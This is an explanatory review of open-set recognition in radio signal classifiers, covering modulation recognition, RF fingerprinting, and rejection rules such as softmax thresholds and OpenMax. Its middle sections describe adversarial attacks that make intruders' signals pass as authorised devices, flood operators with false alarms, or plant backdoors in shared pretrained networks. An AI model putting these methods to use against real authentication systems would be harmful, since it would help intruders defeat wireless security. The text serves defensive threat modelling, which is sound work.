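# Open-set recognition in radio signal classification under adaptive adversaries

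## Radio signal classifiers and the problem of unknown signals

A radio signal classifier assigns a short recording of a radio transmission to a category, which may be its modulation (the way the sender encoded data on the radio wave) or the individual device that sent it. Over the past decade, researchers have mostly built these classifiers as neural networks that learn from labelled recordings. Such a network has a fixed list of categories, but a receiver picks up many signals that belong to none of them. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying the signals that belong to a listed category and labelling the rest "unknown". This is harder when the sender of an unlisted signal tries to make it pass for a listed one.

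### I/Q samples, modulation and noise

A transmitter sends out a sine wave at a chosen frequency, the carrier, and conveys information by changing that wave. At any moment the wave has an amplitude $A$ (its height) and a phase $\phi$ (how far along its cycle it is). Receivers record both by way of a trigonometric identity, which PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a chapter of an online textbook on software radio, uses to explain the method. With $f$ for the carrier frequency and $\omega=2\pi f$, it reads:

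$$I\cos\omega t+Q\sin\omega t=A\cos(\omega t-\phi),\qquad A^2=I^2+Q^2,\quad \tan\phi=Q/I$$

A wave of any amplitude and phase is the sum of two fixed waves a quarter of a cycle apart, with weights $I$ ("in phase") and $Q$ ("quadrature"). An I/Q sample is one such pair of weights. For example, $I=0.7$, $Q=-0.4$ represents a wave with an amplitude of 0.806 and a phase of about −30 degrees. The receiver removes the carrier frequency before recording, so the samples capture the changes the sender made to the wave and any that occurred in transit.

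Modulation is the rule for changing a radio wave to carry information. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) switches the wave's phase between two values, so each setting of the wave, called a symbol, carries one bit. QPSK uses four phases and carries two bits per symbol, and 8PSK uses eight phases. QAM16 and QAM64 (quadrature amplitude modulation) vary amplitude and phase together, choosing among 16 or 64 settings. Other digital schemes shift the frequency, and analog schemes such as AM and FM vary the wave to follow a signal such as a voice. Plotting the symbols of a phase or amplitude scheme with $I$ on one axis and $Q$ on the other gives a pattern of dots called a constellation. Much of modulation recognition consists of identifying the constellation from a few blurred dots.

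The blur comes partly from noise, which engineers measure by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\ \text{decibels (dB)}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the signal and the noise have equal power. At 18 dB the signal has about 63 times the power of the noise, and at −20 dB the noise has 100 times the power of the signal. Other distortions occur because copies of the signal bounce off buildings and arrive late (multipath fading), movement shifts the frequency, and the transmitter's and receiver's clocks run at slightly different rates.

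### From a window of samples to a score for each class

*Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) describes an early classifier whose input is a window of 128 consecutive I/Q samples, arranged as a table with two rows ($I$ and $Q$) and 128 columns. The window lasts roughly 128 microseconds and covers 8 to 16 symbols. In the larger of the paper's two networks, 256 filters, each three samples wide, slide along the rows, and each gives a high value wherever the samples match its pattern, such as a sudden step. Another 80 filters then span both rows and detect patterns that involve $I$ and $Q$ together. The network learns these filters in training, whereas radio engineers have long designed filters by hand to match the symbols they expect. A layer of 256 units combines what the filters detected, and a final layer outputs one number $z_k$ for each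 of the 11 modulations.

The softmax function turns these raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{z_i}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, and the prediction is the class with the largest $p_k$. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1.

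On simulated signals this network reached 87.4% accuracy over all noise levels. At low SNR it needed 2.5 to 5 dB less signal than the best classifiers built on hand-designed statistics, while above 5 dB the two approaches did about equally well. At 18 dB the network still classified some 8PSK signals as QPSK and some wideband FM as AM. O'Shea and his co-authors attributed the FM errors to pauses in the speech, when both schemes send only a carrier. The QPSK errors, they argued, arise because the four QPSK points are also 8PSK points, so an 8PSK signal with the right bits is identical to QPSK. This overlap is real, but it cannot explain much of the confusion. With random bits and at least eight symbols in a window, the chance that all of them fall on one QPSK-shaped half of the 8PSK pattern is at most $2\times(1/2)^8$, under 1%, so any confusion beyond that has to come from distortion.

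### Naming the modulation and naming the device

The survey *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (2026) defines automatic modulation recognition as identifying the modulation of a received signal without knowing it in advance. A receiver must know the modulation before it can decode the signal. Spectrum monitoring also requires this information, because operators and regulators want to know who is transmitting in a band and whether they are allowed to. O'Shea's talk on this use, *Radio Spectrum Analytics* (2016), listed unauthorised transmissions, malicious or accidental, among the things to look for.

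RF fingerprinting, also called radio frequency fingerprint identification, asks which physical transmitter sent a signal. Two radios of the same model sending the same data differ slightly because no factory makes identical parts. Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security*, follow the signal from the transmitter to the recording $y$ in three steps:

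$$s=\mathcal{F}_k(x),\qquad r=h*s,\qquad y=\mathcal{R}(r)+n$$

Here $x$ is the ideal signal, $s$ is the signal that leaves device $k$, and $r$ is the signal that reaches the receiver. The device's fingerprint is $\mathcal{F}_k$, the distortion it adds. The effect of the path through the air is $h$, and the asterisk stands for convolution, which sums the delayed copies of the signal. $\mathcal{R}$ is the distortion from the receiver's parts, and $n$ is noise. Three components of the fingerprint come up often.

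Carrier frequency offset is the difference between the transmitter's and receiver's oscillator frequencies, and it makes the constellation rotate steadily. At a 2.4 GHz carrier, an oscillator error of one part in a million gives an offset of 2.4 kHz, which rotates the constellation by about 110 degrees within a 128-microsecond window. I/Q imbalance means that the $I$ and $Q$ branches differ in strength or are not exactly a quarter-cycle apart, which stretches or skews the constellation. *Bluetooth Fingerprint Identification Under Domain Shift Through Transient Phase Derivative* (2025) attributes it to component mismatches and manufacturing variation. Amplifier nonlinearity appears when the power amplifier works outside its linear range. According to *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (2026), it distorts amplitude and phase, most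 of all at high input power.

These flaws are small enough for an ordinary receiver to correct while it decodes, and they are hard to isolate. Motion also produces a frequency offset, and in the equations above $h$ and $\mathcal{R}$ act on the signal together with $\mathcal{F}_k$. A network trained on raw samples can therefore learn to recognise the room or the receiver along with the device.

The main use of fingerprinting is device authorisation. Many cheap connected devices lack the power or computing capacity for cryptography, and a fingerprint check adds no load to them because all the processing happens at the receiver. *To See or Not to See* (Feng and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) surveys fingerprinting for WiFi, Bluetooth, ZigBee, LoRa (a long-range, low-power radio standard), RFID tags and drones. Some of the WiFi, Bluetooth and RFID studies covered thousands of devices, while one drone study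 worked at a range of only about 8 metres. Few of the studies tested deliberate imitation of a legitimate device.

### Why a closed-set classifier must name a known class

The classifier described so far is a closed-set classifier, one whose designers assume that every input belongs to a class in the training data. The softmax formula builds in that assumption because the probabilities sum to 1 over the $K$ known classes, one of them is always the largest, and no output represents "something else".

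An unknown signal can get a high top probability, so the many systems that treat a low top probability as the sign of an unknown signal can miss it. This happens because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a network with three classes gives scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top probability is 94%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 also give 94%, although each score is 10 lower. The second set could come from a signal that resembles no known class but is a little closer to one than to the others.

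Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2020), in *Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization*, describe the same fault geometrically. A closed-set classifier draws boundaries that divide the whole space of possible signals among the known classes, including regions that contain no training signals. A signal from a new transmitter therefore receives the label of the nearest known class, and an authorisation system admits an intruder as a legitimate device. More training data does not solve this, because nobody can record every transmitter.

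Open-set recognition changes the task. The training data cover a set of known classes $\mathcal{K}$. In use, signals arrive both from $\mathcal{K}$ and from a set of unknown classes $\mathcal{U}$ that shares no member with it. For each signal the system must either name the right member of $\mathcal{K}$ or reject the signal as unknown, and it has to learn to do so without examples from $\mathcal{U}$. Hanna and her co-authors split the job, for a received signal $\mathbf{y}$ from transmitter $T$ and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of authorised transmitters, into a hypothesis test and a choice:

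$$\mathcal{H}_0: T\in\mathcal{A}\quad\text{against}\quad \mathcal{H}_1: T\notin\mathcal{A},\qquad\text{then}\qquad \hat{A}=\arg\max_{T\in\mathcal{A}}\Pr(T\mid\mathbf{y})$$

Anomaly detection tests only whether a signal is known or unknown. It treats all known classes as one "normal" class and draws a single boundary around them. That is enough for access control that only admits or refuses devices, but not where authorised devices have different privileges or where a spectrum monitor must identify the modulation. Anomaly detection can also be less accurate, because a single boundary around several separate clusters can enclose the gaps between them, and an unknown signal that falls in a gap passes as normal. Open-set recognition draws a boundary around each class separately.

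Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals*, adapted a small language model to read radio signals and trained it on some of 11 simulated modulations, keeping the others back as unknowns. Their simplest baseline rejects a signal when the top softmax probability falls below a threshold. The table gives its results at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB and shows how badly a good closed-set classifier can do on unknown signals. The detection rate is the share of unknown signals that the system rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of known signals that it wrongly rejects. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate over all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

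| Unknown classes | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAM16, QAM64 | 97.0% | 0.895 | 48% |
| QAM16, QAM64, 8PSK | 98.0% | 0.650 | 8% |
| QAM16, QAM64, 8PSK, QPSK | 97.9% | 0.670 | 19% |
| QAM16, QAM64, 8PSK, QPSK, AM-DSB | 99.2% | 0.720 | 44% |

Accuracy on known classes barely changes between rows and is almost useless for predicting the detection rate in the last column. In the second row the detection rate is 8%, while rejecting signals at random would give 5%. In that row 8PSK is unknown and the closely related QPSK is known, so the network can label 8PSK signals as QPSK. The rows also differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the effect of similarity, but it fits the confusion that O'Shea and his co-authors saw between the same two modulations.

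### Adversarial examples

Nobody in that experiment was trying to fool the classifier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model misclassify it. Random noise of the same size would often leave the classification unchanged, because the effect depends on the direction of the change. The attacker finds that direction using the gradient, as in training, but adjusts the signal instead of the network.

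The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. In the form given by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks*, it reads:

$$x_{adv}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original signal, which is 256 numbers for a 128-sample window. The label $y$ is the correct class, $\theta$ is the network's weights, and $J$ is the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one entry for each number in $x$, the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose. The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value, and FGSM moves every value by exactly $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

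Taking the sign is the best choice if the loss is approximately linear near $x$. A change $\delta$ then raises the loss by $\sum_i \delta_i\,\partial J/\partial x_i$, and with every $|\delta_i|$ at most $\varepsilon$, the sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ is $\varepsilon$ with the sign of its gradient. Tiny changes suffice because their effects add up. If all 256 gradients have the same size, 256 nudges in the right directions raise the loss 256 times as much as one nudge, while nudges in random directions mostly cancel and typically change it by only about 16 times as much.

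Real losses curve, so the best direction at $x$ may be a poor one a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each:

$$x_{adv}^{i+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_{adv}^{i}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_{adv}^{i},y)\big)\Big)$$

The index $i$ counts the steps, and the step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Each step computes the gradient at the current altered signal $x_{adv}^i$. The projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ keeps every value within $\varepsilon$ of the original, however many steps the attacker takes.

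Both formulas push a signal away from its correct label, which suits an attacker who wants a known signal misread. An unknown signal has no correct label among the known classes, so Yang and her co-authors reverse the attack to get one accepted. They replace $y$ with the known class that the network already scores highest, and subtract the step that FGSM adds. This lowers the loss for that class, raises its probability, and moves the signal away from the region where the system would reject it. These attacks require the gradient, and therefore access to the model or a good substitute, and they assume that the altered input values reach the classifier intact.

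### The RadioML 2016.10A dataset

Much of the evidence on these questions is based on one simulated dataset, which O'Shea and West (2016) built with an open-source software-radio toolkit and described in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*. For the digital modulations, they used the works of Shakespeare as the data, scrambled so that the bits were equally likely. For the analog ones, they used the audio of a podcast episode. They passed the modulated signals through a simulated channel with frequency drift, sample clock drift, fading and noise, and cut out windows of 128 I/Q samples.

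The dataset contains 11 modulations. Eight are digital: BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, QAM16, QAM64, two frequency-shift schemes (GFSK and CPFSK) and PAM4, which uses four amplitude levels. The other three are analog: wideband FM (WBFM) and two kinds of AM (AM-DSB and AM-SSB). Each modulation has 1,000 examples at each of 20 SNR levels, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB, for a total of 220,000 examples. For open-set experiments, researchers leave some modulations out of training and treat them as unknown. The dataset has no information about individual transmitters, so fingerprinting studies need other data.

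O'Shea and West scaled every window to unit energy, so a perturbation budget can be compared directly with the signal. The squares of a window's 256 numbers sum to 1, so a typical value is 1/16, or 0.0625. An FGSM change with $\varepsilon=0.01$ then has an energy of about 0.026, some 16 dB below the signal. On data scaled differently, the same $\varepsilon$ could be negligible or could overwhelm the signal.

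Simulation gives perfect labels and lets anyone repeat an experiment, but errors in the code affect every result that uses the data, and this code has several. It takes the audio for the analog modulations from the first 10,000 samples of the podcast file, before the sound starts, so those examples carry faint noise instead of speech. The frequency drift, which should range up to 500 Hz, almost always stays within about 6 Hz. An error in the noise formula doubles the decibel figure, so a signal labelled 18 dB has an SNR of about 36 dB. Experiments that use only the 18 dB examples, such as those of Yang and her co-authors, therefore involve almost noiseless reception. RML22, the dataset used for the table above, corrects these errors.

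The older dataset is still in use. The 2022 survey *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* reported that most research in the field used it as the benchmark, and *HFEMCNet* (2026), which proposes a compact modulation classifier, still uses it for its experiments. DeepSig, the company that distributes the dataset, now offers it for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to make their own datasets from real signals.

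## Stating what the opponent can do

The gradient attacks described above assume an opponent who knows the network's weights and can write directly to its input. Few real opponents can do both, and the senders of many unknown signals have no interest in the classifier. Security engineers therefore start from a threat model, a written statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can do. Designers of an open-set system need one before they choose a rejection rule, because a rule that rejects unknown signals from senders who ignore the classifier may fail against a sender who has studied the rule.

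### Four cases that need separate tests

Studies of rejection often mix four cases, which differ in whether the signal comes from a known class and whether anyone altered it to change the classifier's decision.

| | Nobody is trying to change the decision | An opponent is trying to change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal from an unknown class** | A new device or modulation appears on the band | The sender makes the signal look like a known class |
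| **Signal from a known class** | Ordinary shift: another day, place or receiver | Someone makes the signal look unknown |

The usual open-set experiment covers only the indifferent sender, and the detection rates of 8% to 48% in the earlier table are for this case. Even this case is hard to measure. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that earlier fingerprinting studies found performance depends heavily on which transmitters the designers authorise and which they hold back as unknowns. A good result on one split is therefore weak evidence about another.

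Ordinary distribution shift can make a system reject known devices or accept unknown ones. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies fingerprinting systems moved to a new receiver. The new hardware distorts every signal a little differently, so the network becomes less confident about registered devices and the system rejects some of them. Engineers can adapt the network by aligning signals from the new receiver with those from the old one, but this may also pull unregistered devices into the regions of known classes.

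Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) named two kinds of attack in their study of image classifiers, *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*. A false familiarity attack makes an unknown input look known, and a false novelty attack makes a known input look unknown. They expected false novelty to be harder to achieve because the attacker may have to lower the scores of many classes at once, while false familiarity requires a high score for only one. Their experiments supported this, as long as the attacker knew which inputs were from known classes.

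An opponent can cause false familiarity, where the classifier accepts an intruder's signal as known, or false novelty, where it rejects known signals as unknown and raises too many alarms for the operator to check. Suppose a monitoring station receives 10,000 known signals a day and wrongly rejects 5% of them, which gives its operator 500 alarms to check. An opponent who raises that rate to 50% produces 5,000 alarms, and the operator must find the real intruder among them. The operator may then loosen the threshold, which admits more unknown signals.

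Ordinary shift and false novelty look alike to the operator because both make the system reject signals it used to accept. Resetting the threshold on recent traffic is a sensible response to ordinary shift, but if an opponent caused the change, the reset lets that opponent influence the new threshold.

Some attacks involve no unknown signal. Ships broadcast their position and an identity number, and *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) considers an enrolled vessel that transmits under another vessel's number. Its fingerprint is enrolled, so a test for unknown devices accepts it. The system must also check that the fingerprint matches the claimed identity. Similarly, an attacker may want a classifier to mistake one known modulation for another, which was the aim of the early attacks on modulation classifiers.

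### What the opponent knows

Most authors grade attackers by their knowledge of the model. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses four grades. A white-box attacker has both the network and its training data. There are two kinds of grey-box attacker, one with only the network and one with only the data. A black-box attacker has neither, and must train a substitute network, called a surrogate, on other recordings. The attacker then computes a perturbation that fools the surrogate and hopes it also fools the real classifier.

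"Black-box" does not have a settled meaning. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) uses it for an attacker who has the entire training dataset but not the network. *Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) uses it for one who can read the network's output scores. In the first black-box experiment by Ma et al., the attacker had new recordings of the victim's ten devices, although a later experiment used different devices. Comparing success rates therefore requires checking what each attacker had.

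Albousayri and Hamdaoui add the receiver to the account. An attacker whose receiver differs from the victim's collects different data. They define three levels of access for fingerprinting:

- **Full access:** the attacker has both the victim's receiver and its classifier.
- **Limited access:** the attacker controls the victim's receiver but not the classifier, and can record through that receiver to train a surrogate.
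- **No access:** the attacker records the target device on separate hardware, in another place, and trains a surrogate on that.

The level makes a large difference to computed perturbations. With a large budget, PGD made a classifier of 12 Bluetooth devices name the attacker's chosen device about 63% of the time, but only with full access. (The study's own attack, which rebuilds the target's fingerprint from estimates of its hardware flaws, worked at all three levels.)

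An attacker can also make up for missing access by using an accomplice. In *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025), a colluder receives signals from both the attacker and the target device and tells the attacker how they differ. The method assumes that a signal that fools the colluder will also fool the legitimate receiver. In Albousayri and Hamdaoui's tests, it worked very well with full access but badly at the other two levels, so the assumption is doubtful when the colluder's receiver hardware differs from the legitimate receiver's.

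An attacker can also learn from the system's replies. *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack* (Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric, 2020) assumes an authenticator that answers every transmission with "accept" or "reject". The attacker's radio passes its samples through a small network that distorts them, and reinforcement learning adjusts this network to make acceptances more frequent.

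In a simulation with ten authorised transmitters and an SNR of 20 dB, nearly all the attacker's signals passed after about 25,600 replies (100 rounds of 256). At one attempt every 3.4 seconds, this would take a day. The attacker also had to know the modulation and pulse shape, and conditions had to stay fairly stable throughout.

The designer partly controls how much an opponent can learn from the system's decisions. A system can stay silent when it rejects a signal, or lock out a sender after a few failures. Even if the system stays silent, an intruder who gets onto the network knows that the last signal passed.

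### Direct injection and over-the-air transmission

Albousayri and Hamdaoui also distinguish two ways of delivering an attack. In direct injection, the experimenter feeds the crafted samples straight into the classifier. In an over-the-air attack, the attacker transmits them, and the transmitter, the path through the air and the victim's receiver each distort the signal before it reaches the classifier. Most earlier fingerprinting attacks used direct injection.

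Flowers and his co-authors had made a similar distinction in 2019, among three places an attack can be launched from. "Direct access" corresponds to direct injection. In "self protect", a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to hide from an eavesdropper. In "cover", a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, and the two signals meet only at the eavesdropper's receiver. Cover is harder because the perturbation has to work without being precisely aligned with the signal.

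Direct injection can show how fragile a classifier is under conditions that favour the attacker. It is an odd model of a real opponent, because someone who can already rewrite data inside the receiver has simpler ways to defeat it. It is least realistic when the system processes the signal before classifying it. Ma and his co-authors added their perturbations to a spectrogram, a table of the signal's strength by time and frequency, after it had been processed to remove the effects of the channel. A real attacker would have to find a radio wave that the receiver would turn into the altered table.

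### Transmit power and the perturbation-to-noise ratio

An image attacker's budget usually depends on what a person would notice. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, one of the first attacks on a neural modulation classifier, replaced the human eye with the noise that every receiver picks up. They defined the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR):

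$$\mathrm{PNR}=\frac{P_{\text{perturbation}}}{P_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \mathrm{PSR}=\frac{P_{\text{perturbation}}}{P_{\text{signal}}},\qquad \mathrm{PNR}=\mathrm{PSR}\times\mathrm{SNR}$$

These are plain ratios, which authors usually quote in decibels. Sadeghi and Larsson considered a perturbation almost imperceptible if it was no stronger than the noise, which is a PNR of at most 1 (0 dB).

To turn a PNR into a budget, note that a received window $x$ contains both signal and noise, so its power is $P_{\text{noise}}(\mathrm{SNR}+1)$. Dividing the power of the perturbation $\delta$ by this gives the rule that Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, used to set the size of their attacks:

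$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}=\frac{\mathrm{PNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squares of a window's values. At an SNR of 10 dB, the signal has 10 times the power of the noise, so a perturbation as strong as the noise has 1/11 of the received power. Its amplitude is therefore $\sqrt{1/11}$, or about 0.30, of the window's. At a PNR of −10 dB, the amplitude ratio is $\sqrt{0.1/11}$, or about 0.095.

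The same perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) allows a larger change relative to the received signal when the SNR is lower. A perturbation as strong as the noise has 0.71 times the amplitude of the received signal at an SNR of 0 dB, and 0.12 times at 18 dB. On RadioML's unit-energy windows at an SNR of 10 dB, PNRs of 0 dB and −10 dB correspond to FGSM changes of about 0.019 and 0.006 per value.

Sadeghi and Larsson attacked the convolutional network of O'Shea and his co-authors on the RadioML 2016.10A data. For each signal, they computed the gradient direction towards every other modulation, found the smallest step along each direction that changed the label, and kept the smallest of these. Perturbations about as strong as the noise caused 100% misclassification at all three SNRs they tried. Much weaker ones still lowered accuracy considerably.

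The noise error in that dataset casts doubt on the claim that the perturbations are "imperceptible". A signal labelled 10 dB has an actual SNR of about 20 dB, so a perturbation with a PNR of 0 dB according to the label has about nine times the power of the actual noise. The network's weakness is still real, because the perturbation is small compared with the signal.

### The channel and the timing

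Sadeghi and Larsson listed three assumptions behind this first attack: the attacker knows the exact input, the attacker knows the network, and the perturbation lines up with the signal sample by sample. They then relaxed all three with a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that works on most inputs. To find it, they computed the gradient directions for a batch of signals and took their first principal component, the direction they had most in common. At a PSR of −10 dB, the pattern cut accuracy by half. A pattern computed on a different network and shifted in time at random did almost as well.

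Zhang, Lambotharan and their co-authors pointed out that the first two assumptions hold automatically if the attacker is the transmitter, who knows the signal and can add the perturbation before sending it. An intruder who disguises an unknown signal as a known one is such a transmitter. The transmitter still doesn't control where the receiver cuts its windows or how accurately it tunes to the carrier.

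Flowers and his co-authors measured how much timing and frequency errors weaken an attack by someone who knows the whole network. With an FGSM perturbation 12 dB weaker than the signal, moving the start of the window by four samples (half a symbol) raised the classifier's accuracy by 20%. A tuning error of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised it by about 10%. Their simulated channel had noise and frequency errors but no fading, so it was still mild.

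Later work modeled the rest of the channel. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) simulates fading, shadowing by obstacles and loss of power with distance, and describes attacks for opponents who know the channel exactly or only its statistics. The modulation classifier remained vulnerable. But in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020), perturbations designed without knowledge of the channel failed at limited power, and a perturbation built for one receiver did not work against another.

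Researchers still differ on which transmission effects to include when they model an attack. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) studies systems whose transmitter and receiver are both neural networks. It found that attacks survived simulated fading, timing errors and frequency offsets, though the channel could weaken them. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) assumes perfect synchronisation and omits the jammer's own channel. It therefore concludes only that the receiver model is vulnerable, which does not show that the attack would work by radio.

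### Keeping the message decodable

A perturbation can also corrupt the transmitter's own message, and fooling an eavesdropper does little good if the intended receiver can no longer read that message. Flowers and his co-authors therefore judged attacks mainly by the bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver decodes wrongly.

How much a perturbation disrupts the transmitter's own communication depends on the modulation. BPSK's constellation points are far apart, and at SNRs above 15 dB, a perturbation only 4 dB weaker than the signal reduced the classifier's accuracy on BPSK to about 0% with no noticeable increase in bit errors. At 10 dB SNR, a perturbation 8 dB weaker than the signal required about 2 dB (60%) more transmit power to keep the same bit error rate, and an eavesdropper at that SNR still recognised the signal 20% of the time. QAM16's points are closer together,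 so a smaller perturbation can turn one symbol into another. A perturbation 4 dB weaker than the signal made about 16% of QAM16's bits wrong before any noise was added.

A usable attack has to limit distortion. Karunaratne and her co-authors kept each transmitted value within a fixed percentage of the original, 20% in their main simulation. When Albousayri and Hamdaoui set a loose limit, the PGD attack that reached 63% with full access had a bit error rate of 14.63%. When they cut the limit to a fifth, PGD did only slightly better than random guessing at every level of access.

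An intruder who needs the receiver to accept and read a message must keep its data readable. An opponent who only wants to set off false alarms has no message to protect, so a test of false novelty should let the attacker corrupt the data, within a power limit.

### Tampering before the system is in use

All the opponents described so far attack a finished classifier. Others may act earlier by planting a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a chosen pattern called a trigger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Unveiling the Threat*, describe an attacker who downloads a public pretrained network for radio signals, retrains it to give preset outputs when a trigger is present, and uploads it as an improved version. Engineers who build a fingerprinting system on that network inherit the backdoor. The attacker doesn't need their data or labels.

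An opponent who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor in the classifier. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), altering 5% of the training data was enough for the trigger to work more than 92% of the time at SNRs from −8 to 10 dB. Accuracy on ordinary signals stayed about the same, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor. A threat model should therefore list where the weights and training data came from and who could have changed them.

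## Choosing a rule for rejecting unknown signals

A rejection rule consists of a score for how much a signal differs from the known classes and a threshold beyond which the system labels it "unknown". The choice of score comes first, because no threshold can separate a known signal from an unknown one with the same score. Designers have no recordings of the unknown signals the system will receive, so every rule rests on an assumption about what those signals look like. An opponent who learns the assumption can try to build a signal that violates it.

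### Softmax confidence

The simplest rule is the baseline from the earlier table, which rejects a signal when its top softmax probability $\max_k p_k$ is below a threshold $\gamma$. Engineers can add it to any trained classifier. It relies on the network spreading probability over several classes when a signal is unknown.

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) found that image classifiers made uncertain predictions for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. They argue that rejecting uncertain predictions is not the same as rejecting unknown classes. In radio, for example, a noisy QPSK signal can get an uncertain prediction even when QPSK is a known class.

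### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult proposed OpenMax, which uses the whole pattern of raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, also called activations. A network that recognises hammerhead sharks usually gives their photographs fairly high scores for other sharks too. An image of something else may match the high hammerhead score without matching the rest of the pattern. OpenMax assumes that unknown inputs give themselves away like this. It works on a network that has finished training:

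1. For each class $k$, average the activations of the correctly classified training examples. This gives the mean activation vector $\mu_k$.
2. Measure how far those examples lie from $\mu_k$, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new signal, compute its distance $d_k$ from each $\mu_k$ and rank the classes by activation. Reduce the activations of the top $\alpha$ classes according to distance, and give what they lose to a new class, "unknown".
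4. Apply softmax to the $K+1$ scores. Reject the signal if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

In formulas, with $r$ for the rank of class $k$:

$$F_k(d)=1-e^{-(d/\lambda_k)^{\kappa_k}},\qquad \omega_k=1-\frac{\alpha-r}{\alpha}F_k(d_k)$$

$$z'_k=\omega_k z_k,\qquad z'_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_{k}(1-\omega_k)z_k$$

The Weibull distribution function $F_k$ has a scale $\lambda_k$ and a shape $\kappa_k$, and some versions first subtract an offset from $d$. $F_k$ is near 0 for a signal close to the class average and near 1 for a signal farther from the average than almost all of the class's own outliers. Classes outside the top $\alpha$ keep a weight $\omega_k$ of 1.

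Suppose a network gives activations of 6, 2 and 1, and $\alpha=3$. If the distances give $F_1=0.9$ and $F_2=0.3$, the first two weights are $1-\tfrac23(0.9)=0.4$ and $1-\tfrac13(0.3)=0.9$. The third class has a rank factor of zero, so it keeps its full activation.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 | 2 | 1 | |
| Softmax probability | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% | |
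| Weight | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | |
| Revised activation | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| OpenMax probability | 17% | 9% | 4% | 69% |

A softmax threshold would accept this signal as class 1, and OpenMax rejects it.

The Weibull function is worth checking before coding the method from the radio literature, because Hanna and colleagues print $e^{-(d/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$, the complement of the function above. Their version would reduce the class score most for a signal at the class average and not at all for a very distant one. The method also needs positive activations. Applying the same weights to the scores of −6, −9 and −10 from the earlier softmax example raises class 1 to −2.4 and gives "unknown" only −4.5, so class 1 wins with a probability of 89%.

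Bendale and Boult argued that OpenMax would accept a crafted image only if it matched the expected scores of all 999 other classes in their classifier. If a classifier has 11 modulations, an attacker has only ten other classes to match. Bendale and Boult also expected OpenMax to miss an input altered to resemble a closely related class, and they left such inputs out of their experiments.

### One binary classifier per known class

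The one-vs-all rule replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each class:

$$q_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}},\qquad \text{reject if } q_k\le\gamma_k \text{ for every } k$$

In training, output $k$ has a target of 1 for signals of class $k$ and 0 for all other signals. The outputs need not sum to 1, so they can all be low for the same signal. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a top output of 98%, while scores of −6, −9 and −10 give 0.25%. Softmax would give the same probabilities for both sets of scores.

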